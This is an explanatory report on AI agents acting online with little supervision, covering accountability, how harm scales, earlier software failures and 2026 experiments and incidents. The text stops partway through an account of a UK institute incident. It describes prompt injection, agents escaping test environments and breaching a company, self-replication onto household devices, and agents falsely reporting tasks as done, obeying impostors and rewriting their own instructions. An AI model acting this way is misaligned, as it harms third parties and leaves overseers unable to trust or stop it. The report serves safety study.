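# AI Agents on the Open Internet with Little Supervision: Accountability, Scale and the Speed of Harm

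## What an unsupervised agent is and who stands behind it

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. A chatbot simply answers a question, whereas an agent may first open twenty web pages, run a small program on the numbers it finds and email somebody about a missing one. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. People use agents to write code, shop and do research, and one person can run many at once.

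Unsupervised agents create an accountability problem on the open internet. An agent's actions reach people and websites that never agreed to deal with it. It often acts faster than anyone could follow, and whoever started it may be asleep. When something goes wrong, somebody has to work out whose agent it was and what it did. How hard that is depends a good deal on how agents work and how many companies are involved in each action.

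### How an agent works

Automated programs have bought advertising and traded shares online for years. The Microsoft-funded white paper *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) distinguishes those programs from today's agents by their predictability. A trading bot's builders fixed its objective and permitted actions in advance, so an observer could mostly list what it might do and how it might fail. Nobody can make such a list for an agent that chooses its own steps as it goes.

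An agent works in a loop. The model reads the user's request, a description of the available tools and the results of earlier actions, then writes text that names the next action. The model "decides" only by writing this text and never interacts with a website directly. A surrounding program, which engineers call scaffolding, carries out the action and adds the result to what the model reads next. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit.

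A user might give an agent a harmless errand: "Find me a quiet room in Lisbon for Friday and Saturday, under 120 euros a night, and book it." On the first pass, the model writes a search with the dates filled in, and the scaffolding sends it to a booking site and brings back thirty rooms. On the next, the model requests the pages of the three cheapest. Reviewers of one complain about a bar downstairs, so the model moves on to another. It fills in the form with the user's stored name and card number, submits it, reads the confirmation page and reports that the room is booked. The errand might take fifteen passes and a couple of minutes.

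Nobody told the agent to read reviews or explained what "quiet" means. It may also have accepted a rate without refunds, because the request didn't mention them. Closing the browser tab would have undone everything until the agent submitted the form, which moved money. Tang and Saadé point out more generally that an agent's reasoning errors lead to wrong actions, and that an agent can finish carrying out a flawed plan before anyone detects the flaw. The errand is also open to attack. Strangers wrote the hotel listings, and the model receives them in the same stream of text as the user's request, so a hostile page can include instructions of its own. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

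Agents can also start other agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) describes an agent that calls copies of itself to handle parts of a task. Stopping the original may leave the copies running, and when the paper was written, nobody had a method for detecting that an agent had created another.

### How much a person watches

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the user's role, and the five roles form a usable scale of supervision. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for pieces of work. For example, a traveller booking a hotel searches for rooms and has the agent summarise the reviews. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant gives preferences and feedback, such as whether to stay near the river or the station, while the agent plans and does most of the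 job. The consultant can ask for changes but cannot take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential, such as pay. An observer can read a log of the agent's activity but can only intervene by using an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, and that a very capable model can operate at any of the five levels. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day without a user and harm nobody. The worrying combination is high autonomy with access to a browser and a credit card.

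For accountability, supervision means that a human can see what an agent does and stop it before the harm is done. An observer who never opens the log can switch the agent off but isn't supervising it. The approver is a harder case, because the design relies on supervision that only the user can provide. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers, and there is now data on it.

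Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission requests from the company's programming agent. That alone proves little, since most requests are probably routine. So Anthropic had a research vendor run 1,053 paid testers through a coding session in which one request, partway through, showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

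Anthropic published this to justify replacing the human approver with that check, and the testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. People guarding their own database may well read more carefully. But the decline over a session is what we would expect from boredom, and it happened when each person had only one agent to supervise.

As the number of agents grows, one person soon can't review all their requests carefully. Suppose each agent asks for permission once a minute and a careful reading takes fifteen seconds. Four agents would take up all of one person's time. With twenty, a new request would arrive every three seconds, and reading them carefully would take five people who do nothing else. One person overseeing twenty agents must either let them wait, which defeats the purpose of running so many, or approve requests without reading them carefully.

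One compromise is to ask a person only about the steps that matter. Claude Code users seem to pay more attention to bigger questions, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. But something has to identify the steps that matter, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether an agent can do so reliably. Tang and Saadé add that tools with little risk on their own can do serious damage when used in sequence, so a person who sees only one step may find nothing to object to.

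From August 2026, an automated check replaced step-by-step approval by default in new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other apps, though it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Based on Anthropic's figures, the check may prevent more harm than a tired human would, but there is still less supervision in the sense that fewer people know what their agents are doing.

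### How long agents can work alone

The usual measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's 50% horizon is how long a human needs for software tasks that the AI solves half the time, as Fithian (2026) explains in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The stricter 80% horizon is four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, according to the METR chart reproduced in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

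The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Long tasks are also scarce. METR (2026) had only 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, even after adding tasks in January. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. They added longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on work that called for judgment. For example, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them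 useful, according to Newsroom America.

Naam, a commentator who thinks forecasters rely too heavily on METR's chart, compares it with what AI companies report about their own work. At the same 80% success rate, the companies' tasks are about nine minutes long at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist may finish the same task up to ten times faster. Naam attributes the rest to real work being messier than a benchmark. The range therefore runs from hours for tidy tasks that a computer can check to minutes for untidy ones. Neither figure limits the harm, because an agent that fails at its task has still taken every action along the way.

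*measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that METR's hours measure how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent runs. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in the three months before February 2026, when manual approval was still the default. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were trusting the agent more as well as getting better models.

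### Who stands behind one action

Suppose a travel company offers the agent to its customers, and the Lisbon errand goes wrong. The confirmation page loads slowly, so the agent treats the booking as failed and tries another guesthouse on another site. It keeps repeating this and ends up with six reservations on six sites, all payable on arrival. Five small guesthouses are left holding a room for a guest who won't arrive.

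Several parties had a part in this booking. The developer is the company that trained the model. The deployer, here the travel company, set the agent running and gave it tools and permissions. The user is the traveller who asked for a room. The others are the booking sites, the firm whose computers host the agent, and the guesthouses, which are third parties because the agent affects them though they never agreed to deal with it. Chan and colleagues note that a deployer can generally see all of an agent's outputs, while a service provider sees only those that involve its own service. For the booking, this means roughly the following.

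| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The text going in and out, if it serves the model from its own computers; nothing, if the deployer runs a downloaded copy | Access to a model it serves; it cannot recall a downloaded copy |
| Deployer (travel company) | Every action and result, provided it keeps records | The agent, and any copies it knows about |
| User (traveller) | The final message, plus whatever log the deployer offers | The errand, while it is still running |
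| Service provider (each booking site) | One ordinary reservation | That reservation and that account |
| Hosting provider | Which customer rents the machines and how hard they work | The machines, with everything else on them |
| Third party (guesthouse) | A reservation, then an empty room | Nothing except its own booking |

No booking site has reason to be suspicious. The travel company could see the whole pattern but has no reason to look until a guesthouse complains, and the guesthouse may not know that the travel company exists. One person can also be deployer, user and host at once, by downloading a model and running it on a home computer. That person then has the only full record of what the agent did and the most reason to delete it. Tang and Saadé would add another party, the adversary who manipulates an agent through text it reads. How the law should divide liability among all these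 parties is unsettled.

Inside a company's own network, most of this is manageable. The company issues the accounts, keeps the logs and can switch a program off, and a colleague harmed by a mistake knows which department to ring. The open internet has no administrator to do this. Tang and Saadé describe identity there as based on accounts, with each site tying whatever a user does after logging in to that login. An agent may log in once and then carry out thousands of actions, possibly for several clients and across several services, and its behaviour can look human enough to get past the usual checks for bots. Their evidence is mostly interviews, workshops and existing literature, so it describes the problem but doesn't measure how common it is. An agent that starts on a company network is also on the open internet if it has a web browser.

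### What accountability needs

After an agent causes harm, people need to find out who ran it, what it did, who could have stopped it, and who repairs the harm.

When a travel company's agent books a room at a guesthouse, the reservation may be under a real name without showing that an agent made the booking or that the company was running the agent. Attribution means tracing an action back to the agent and then to the party behind it. Some researchers want agents to carry identifiers for this purpose.

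Finding out what an agent did requires a record of its actions in order, with the instructions and permissions behind them. Tang and Saadé would also want to know who authorised the agent and how its configuration changed over time. Without such a record, an investigator who has identified the right company still can't tell whether a bad instruction or a slow web page caused the problem.

*Who could have stopped it?* Only someone who knew about the problem in time and was able to shut the agent down. In the Lisbon case, the guesthouse notices the problem first but has no way to stop the agent. The travel company could stop it, but is the last to hear. The detection delay is the time between an agent's first harmful action and the moment someone able to stop it notices. Here it might be several days, although the errand took only a few minutes.

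*Who repairs the harm?* Somebody has to pay for the five empty rooms, and somebody, not necessarily the same party, has to fix the agent so that it checks for an existing booking before making another. A booking site might compensate the guesthouse out of goodwill without learning what happened, leaving the agent unfixed. Or an investigation might trace the agent to a deployer that has gone out of business. An accountability gap exists when harm has occurred and nobody can identify a responsible party, or make that party explain or repair it.

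## How harm grows with numbers, speed and delay: theory and earlier machine failures

A single unwanted hotel booking is a nuisance. The harm from a fleet (all the agents one party runs at the same time) depends on how many agents it has, how quickly each one acts, how long they run before someone stops them, and how often an action goes wrong.

If each of N agents takes r actions an hour, together they take N × r actions every hour. If T hours pass before someone stops them, they will have taken N × r × T actions. And if each action has a chance p of doing harm, the expected number of harmful actions is

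H = N × r × T × p

"Expected" here means the average over many repetitions, so H can be a fraction.

### One person and a thousand agents

Suppose a clerk takes 30 actions an hour, such as sending emails, submitting forms and changing files, and one action in 10,000 harms somebody. Over an eight-hour day the clerk takes 240 actions, so a harmful one happens about once every 42 working days. Now suppose 1,000 agents each take 60 actions an hour with the same chance of harm, and nobody stops them for 24 hours. They would take 1.44 million actions, about 144 of them harmful.

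| | N | r (per hour) | T (hours) | p | Expected harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one working day | 1 | 30 | 8 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 agents, stopped after a day | 1,000 | 60 | 24 | 1 in 10,000 | 144 |
| 1,000 agents, stopped after ten minutes | 1,000 | 60 | 1/6 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

Each action by an agent is as likely to cause harm as one by the clerk, yet over the day the agents do 6,000 times as much harm, or one harmful action every ten minutes. Most of the increase comes from their number, which multiplies the harm by 1,000. Their longer hours triple it and their speed doubles it. A company with 1,000 clerks would expect 24 harmful actions a day, much closer to the agents' 144, but it would also have managers and could not hire that many clerks in an afternoon.

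These inputs are illustrative. A deployer can read N and r from its own records, and can usually work out T afterwards if it kept logs. The hardest input to know is p. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need to watch about 30,000 consecutive actions without seeing any harm. Those actions would also have to reflect what the agent will encounter on the open internet, including pages written to mislead it. People may also disagree about what counts as harm. If the true p is ten times the value assumed here, the fleet takes 1,440 harmful actions rather than 144.

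Stopping the fleet after ten minutes instead of a day has the same effect as making every agent 144 times more careful. A deployer can also cap N, r and T directly, but can only estimate p and hope to improve it.

The formula has serious gaps. It counts a rude email and a deleted hospital database as one harmful action each, so estimating damage also requires the average loss per harmful action, which a few very bad actions may dominate. It also treats p as fixed, although an agent that has misunderstood its task may do harm at every step. Finally, H is an average, which can hide how the agents affect one another.

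### When all the agents fail together

If each of 1,000 agents has a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day, one fails per day on average. If the failures are independent, about 37% of days have no failures, another 37% have exactly one, and roughly one day in 1,700 has more than five.

Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and it misreads a certain kind of web page that turns up on one day in a thousand. All 1,000 fail on that day and none fail on the other 999, so the average is still one failure a day. This is correlated failure, where many agents make the same mistake because they share a model, an instruction or a piece of information.

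A deployer whose agents fail independently will probably see a failure in the first few days and can fix its cause while the damage is small. If the agents all fail together, there is a 69% chance that the first year passes without incident. A clean record is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for a fleet of identical agents than for the same number of unrelated ones.

Real fleets fall somewhere in between. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, ρ, which runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (all fail together). With q as each agent's chance of failing, the variance of the number of failures is

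N × q × (1 − q) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical day is from the average. In the example, it is about 1 when ρ is 0 and about 32 when ρ is 1. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to 3.3, because ρ is multiplied by N − 1. So a correlation too weak to notice between two agents can matter a lot among a thousand.

Separate companies may also run their agents on the same model, which would extend the correlation across their fleets. Using a second copy of the model to check the first may not help much, since both can miss the same errors. Ordinary software has already caused failures on this scale. In 2024, a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world, according to Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*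 (2026).

### When a discovery spreads

Agents can also acquire a shared failure while they are running. One agent might find an unguarded database and tell others about it. The standard model for this kind of spread is the logistic equation, which epidemiologists use for infections:

dI/dt = β × I × (1 − I/K)

Here I is the number of agents that have the discovery, K is the number that could ever have it, and β is how many others each agent tells per hour at the start. The left-hand side is the rate at which I grows. Early on, almost every message reaches an agent that doesn't yet know, so I grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/β hours (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Later, most messages reach agents that already know, and the term in brackets stops the growth.

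Suppose one agent in a fleet of 1,000 makes a discovery, and each agent that has it tells one other per hour. The number of agents that have it doubles about every 42 minutes at first. After three hours about 20 agents have the discovery, after seven hours about 520, and after ten hours about 960. Someone who checked after three hours would find 98% of the fleet behaving normally.

Delay increases harm much more steeply here than in the first formula. If somebody stops the fleet after three hours, the agents will have spent a combined total of about 19 hours acting on the discovery. If somebody stops it after six hours, the total will be about 340 hours, so doubling the delay multiplies the harm by about 18.

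The equation describes agents that meet at random and pass information to one other agent at a time. Information could spread faster on a shared message board, like the one used by the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, since one post reaches every reader. But an agent may ignore what it reads or fail to make it work.

### The Slammer worm

Slammer is a good test of the spread model because researchers measured its growth almost from the first second. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. On 25 January 2003, it attacked machines running Microsoft's database software. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) had already warned that attackers could rapidly take control of vast numbers of computers.

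Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, tracked the outbreak through the traffic it sent to blocks of internet addresses, including an otherwise unused network at the University of Wisconsin. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, which gives a β of about 4.9 per minute. (Their figure of 7 per minute is the number of doublings.) The worm infected at least 75,000 machines in all, reaching more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

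Starting from one infected machine out of 75,000, the logistic equation predicts that the worm would reach 90% of them in just under three minutes. The real spread matched the curve closely during the early growth, the period that matters most to anyone hoping to intervene. It then fell behind because, after about three minutes, infected machines were sending 55 million probes a second to find more machines to infect, and this traffic clogged the networks through which the worm spread.

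Many sites began blocking the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour, which was quick by human standards, but by then it had reached nearly every machine it could. Slammer had no instructions to damage anything. Moore, Paxson and colleagues report in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that its traffic alone still disrupted cash machines, flights and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. They conclude that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

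A fleet of agents could act too fast for its supervisors in much the same way, and do damage without anyone intending it. Slammer was also a correlated failure, since every victim had the same flaw. It left an accountability gap as well. Moore and colleagues wrote that worms of this kind had so far hindered attribution and prosecution.

The comparison is weaker for an agent that has to copy itself. Slammer was 376 bytes long, fitted into a single packet of data and needed no reply from its target. A language model takes up gigabytes, and someone or something has to start it on the new machine. Agents that are already running only need to pass on a discovery, which can take a few sentences, roughly the length of Slammer. Each agent still has to read the message and work out what to do, which takes seconds or minutes.

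Slammer was also easy to recognise. Network operators could block it with one simple rule because it always used the same channel, which carried little ordinary traffic. Moore and colleagues note that if it had used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm. Agents routinely use that web channel, so blocking them the same way would also block ordinary web traffic.

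### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost control of its own software. In 45 minutes, while processing 212 customer orders, the software made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million. These details come from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a settlement with the SEC, the US stock market regulator, in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

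The fault was small. A technician installing new code on eight servers missed one, which still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old program, so the missed server began running it again. The program had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and never retested the program. It could therefore no longer detect that an order was complete, and it kept sending more. The hotel-booking agent that made six reservations also failed to detect that its task was complete.

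In the formula, N was one server at first. That server and those that later joined it completed an average of about 1,500 trades a second, and T was 45 minutes. The surprising input is p, which had been close to zero for years and then rose to almost one, because every order sent for a request that Knight had already filled was an error. An estimate of p from the software's past record would have been no help.

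Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the old program by name, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior employees saw an unusually large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. No automatic control enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

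So the detection delay was short, and most of T passed after people had noticed that something was wrong. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so the old program handled orders there too and the fault spread from one server to all eight.

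An agent's deployer could easily do the same. It might see the trouble, hesitate to shut down something valuable, and make matters worse with a hasty repair. It might also fix too little afterwards, as Knight had. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when test data got into live trading, and it had fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

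But Knight was far better placed than many deployers of agents to stop the harm and answer for it. It controlled the servers and the connection to the market, and regulators knew whose trades they were. It bore most of the loss itself, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC (2013) said the fine was its first enforcement action under its rule on market access. Other investors did feel the effects. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight made more than half of the trades. Still, a company that expects to lose its own money has a strong reason to watch its software, whereas with agents on the open internet, strangers may bear the whole loss.

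Knight's software was also much easier to check than an agent. The SEC faulted the firm for not comparing the orders leaving the system with those entering it, a comparison that would have exposed the problem at once. An agent may properly take five actions or fifty to fulfil one request, and nobody can set the right number in advance. A deployer can still count the actions that matter most, and would notice if an agent asked to reserve one room had reserved six.

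### What would turn large harm into a catastrophe

Knight eventually disconnected its system, and network operators filtered out Slammer's traffic. A catastrophe is more likely if nobody can stop an incident, or if it reaches systems that many lives depend on.

Persistence is an agent's ability to keep running after the people in charge try to stop it, so T in the formula would continue past that point. Self-copying would let N grow without anyone starting new agents. Both need resources, chiefly computing power and the money to rent it. The formula has no term for access to critical systems, such as electricity, water, transport or banking, though such access would raise the damage from each harmful action.

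These abilities support one another. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described to Boston 25 News an agent that finds outside computers to run on. Its developer could no longer switch it off, and whoever was paying for those computers might not know it was there. The agent could then spread by breaking into more machines or getting hold of money.

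Software can cause a disaster without being able to copy itself or resist removal. The 2024 software update could do neither, and it did its damage because critical systems around the world had installed it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, says of agents in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that an incident can be a disaster without involving the whole internet.

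### The warning of an internet-wide botnet

*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports on an essay of 12 September 2026 in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked devices under someone's remote control, and criminals already use botnets of ordinary malware to flood websites with traffic. The damage from such a swarm might reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the passages in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*.

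Amodei was extrapolating from the Hugging Face breach. He granted that it had caused little economic damage, but argued that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions could cause a catastrophe. This is a weaker claim than predicting that one will happen. Sabin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Amodei gave few details of how such a takeover would work.

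#### What the copying tests found

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues had already built RepliBench to test parts of this scenario. Its tests cover obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), getting the copy to run on another computer and keeping it running there. None of the five models they tested posed a credible threat, but the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly.

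Some tests set an easier task. Researchers at Fudan University reported that two fairly weak models made running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of attempts. The essay *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* finds the result plausible but argues that researchers need to ask which kinds of self-replication matter. *SOCK* (2025), another set of tests, distinguishes copying a file on one machine from copying to a neighbouring machine, which is harder and more relevant to the risk. Eight models completed 26 of 40 attempts across its tasks. All of these tests took place in controlled environments, where nobody was trying to keep the models out or remove the copies.

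Anthropic published the most relevant tests on 12 October 2026, a month after Amodei's essay. The tests used cheap household devices to run models that anyone can download. In one test, fifteen television boxes together ran a single model, but slowly. In another, a smaller model set up AI software on eight of nine types of hardware, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026).

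Only one downloadable model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole cycle of finding a device, copying an AI system onto it and continuing from there. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) reports that it reached all eight test devices in four of five runs. But the devices were imitations, and the researchers left out the break-in, saying earlier work had already shown that small models could manage it. Models small enough to run on such devices could do many of the separate steps but could not reliably complete the cycle. Anthropic projected that they would be able to by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Even a model that can do each step in a laboratory may fail to complete them in sequence on a real device, such as someone's television.

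When copies of a small model passed notes on what had worked to the next generation, the success rate in setting up new devices rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. In the logistic equation, the rate of spread, β, is constant, but if copies learn as they spread, β would rise over time, at least until they ran out of easy improvements.

The copying itself was slow. Setting up the software on a new device took between 28 and 150 hours, depending on the model. Anthropic used Kimwolf, a real botnet of about two million devices, as its yardstick and estimated that a fleet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model. Reaching that number from a single copy takes 17 doublings. If every copy made one more in the time the setup took, this would take between three weeks and three and a half months, whereas Slammer made about as many doublings in minutes. This rough estimate leaves out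 failures and the time needed to break in, but also the possibility that a copy works on several devices at once.

Human defenders could do a lot in three weeks if they noticed. Internet providers cleared 92% of the devices in Mirai, an earlier botnet, within 14 days by isolating infected networks, according to *Anthropic предупреждает*. Anthropic's researchers expect that botnets run by AI could adapt to such measures, and they point out that these botnets have no central machine to switch off.

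#### The engineering reply

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks AI companies can control the recent escapes of agents from their test environments. He said the problem is probably "as simple as engineering" (Big Technology, 2026). He was talking about those escapes, not specifically the botnet forecast, but his view fits with how several security researchers see the forecast. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told Boston 25 News that the agents had done what their training rewarded and that security at the test sites was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed the Hugging Face breach on negligence.

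Earlier failures give good support for the view that escapes have engineering solutions. The SEC found that a simple double-check by a second person could have averted Knight's loss, but Knight had no rule requiring one. Microsoft had released a repair for the flaw behind Slammer six months before the worm appeared, yet tens of thousands of machines still didn't have it. Even if every escape has an engineering solution, somebody has to apply it everywhere that matters. Big Technology reports that the escapes have become hard to keep count of, which is some evidence that companies aren't applying the solutions reliably yet.

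Other critics doubt that a takeover of the whole internet is feasible. Misra told CBS News that the internet's diversity is a defence, since its routers come from many manufacturers and run different operating systems. A worm like Slammer needs its victims to share a flaw. An agent that can work out a new approach for each device would weaken this defence. The success on eight of nine hardware types is some evidence that agents can do this, but it involved setting up software on devices rather than breaking into them.

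The main disagreement is about computing power. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, whereas an AI swarm needs models and expensive chips. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can watch it and cut it off, and if it uses a downloaded one, the attacker has to pay for the computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

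Anthropic's tests suggest that the cost of computing is a slightly weaker limit on the spread of copies, because hijacked devices would supply computing for free. But all 133,000 copies together would have at most the computing power of about 40 specialised AI chips, or roughly one chip for every 3,300 copies. That might be enough to sustain a nuisance that is very hard to remove, but it is unlikely to be enough to seize the internet. Breaking into data centres would provide much more computing power, but Anthropic's experiments didn't show a model doing that.

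Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's account, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). Anthropic does have a commercial interest, since it sells models that compete with the downloadable ones it tested. So does Nvidia, which sells chips to companies that a slowdown would hurt. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, which sells neither models nor chips, told Global News that the chance of AI models spreading on their own is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

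The more limited danger seems better supported. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that a swarm would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. It could do this without millions of television boxes or months of copying.

### The outages of November 2026

Two months after Amodei's warning, a run of outages seemed to some people to confirm it. Microsoft's email and workplace services failed around the world on 12 November 2026. The next day, a communications fault led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, to halt departures nationwide. United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase also had trouble. By one researcher's count, this was probably the worst run of technology outages in 13 years, according to TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years*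 (2026).

On 16 November, Markwayne Mullin, the US Homeland Security Secretary, told Fox News that a technology expert had suggested "super intelligence" as a possible cause of the outages. In this account, AI programs that rewrite their own code were overwhelming older systems. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) notes that Mullin didn't name the expert, identify any such program or offer technical evidence. He also said he was 98% certain the outages weren't cyberattacks.

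Microsoft traced its outage to a software defect that had gone unnoticed since July. Extra traffic exposed the defect while about 14% of server capacity was out of use. As servers failed, their work moved to the remaining ones and overloaded those too, until more than 80% had stopped responding. The FAA's old equipment became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and investigators were looking at newly installed routers. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause and that the FAA's head said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related".

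Those findings were preliminary, and the FAA still didn't know why the routers had caused the overload. But the case for AI involvement was based on little more than the timing. Findlay Whitelaw of the security company Exabeam told TechRadar that a cluster of outages doesn't establish a common cause, and that so many services depend on a handful of platforms that one failure can look like many separate ones.

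## Controlled experiments with agents that can reach real systems

Nobody can tell from an outage alone whether an agent caused it. In an experiment, researchers know which agents were running and what instructions they had, and can usually read a record of every step. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, some with agents that could send real emails or reach real websites. Their results mainly provide evidence about p, the chance that an action does harm. Two of the experiments reached people who had not agreed to take part, so they were also incidents, with a deployer, third parties and a detection delay.

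### Six agents and twenty researchers

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents early in 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Each agent had an owner, the person who configured it and controlled its permissions. The agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the owner's files. It also had an email account, access to a private chat server, memory that lasted between conversations and unrestricted use of the command line. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

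Some of the researchers made ordinary requests, while others posed as somebody else, tried to use up an agent's resources or attempted prompt injection. The paper describes eleven cases from the two weeks. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, gave away sensitive information, ran destructive commands and consumed computing resources without limit. They also picked up unsafe practices from one another. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the machine showed that it hadn't. Anyone who supervises an agent by reading its final message, as the traveller with the Lisbon booking probably would, could miss such a failure.

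It isn't obvious who should answer for some of these failures, even with the full chat logs. During a conflict over keeping some information confidential, one agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email client. It never properly checked that the information was gone. One could blame the people in the conversation, the company that trained the model to respond as it did, or the owner, who gave the agent control of a computer without a tool for deleting email.

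The agents were also vulnerable to people who posed as their owners, because the name on a chat message shows only who the sender claims to be. The impostor is the obvious culprit but may be impossible to find. The remaining candidates for blame are the owner, who put the agent in a shared channel, and the software project, which gave the agent no reliable way to check who was speaking. Blame is also hard to assign when one agent passes an unsafe practice to another. The second agent's owner may never have heard of the first agent, and the first agent's owner gave the second agent no instructions.

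An investigator couldn't settle such questions just by reading an agent's instructions, because the agents could rewrite their own instruction files. A file found after an incident may contain the owner's words, the agent's additions, or text that a stranger persuaded the agent to add. Shapira and colleagues tracked the edits that one of their agents made, which an ordinary owner might not think to do.

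The study can't be used to estimate how often these failures occur, because the researchers were looking for failures and nobody counted how many attempts it took to find them. They chose eleven cases to represent what they found. The paper also describes five attempts that did not succeed, including a request for help with forging emails, which the agent refused. The cases establish that these failures can happen with this software and these permissions, and as the paper points out, a single clear example is enough for that.

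The agents were also less independent than the title suggests, because people initiated most of their actions. Agents could start work by themselves through a check-in every thirty minutes or a schedule of tasks, but both were unreliable for much of the study. Even after a repair, the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions. The study also had more than three researchers per agent, whereas the worry about fleets is that one person may have dozens of agents. The experiment is therefore better evidence about agents obeying the wrong people than about unsupervised agents.

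### The UK institute's 122 runs

On the morning of 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of their testing systems. They traced it to an agent that was trying to insert malicious code into strangers' software. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team stopped all test runs within an hour of the alert.

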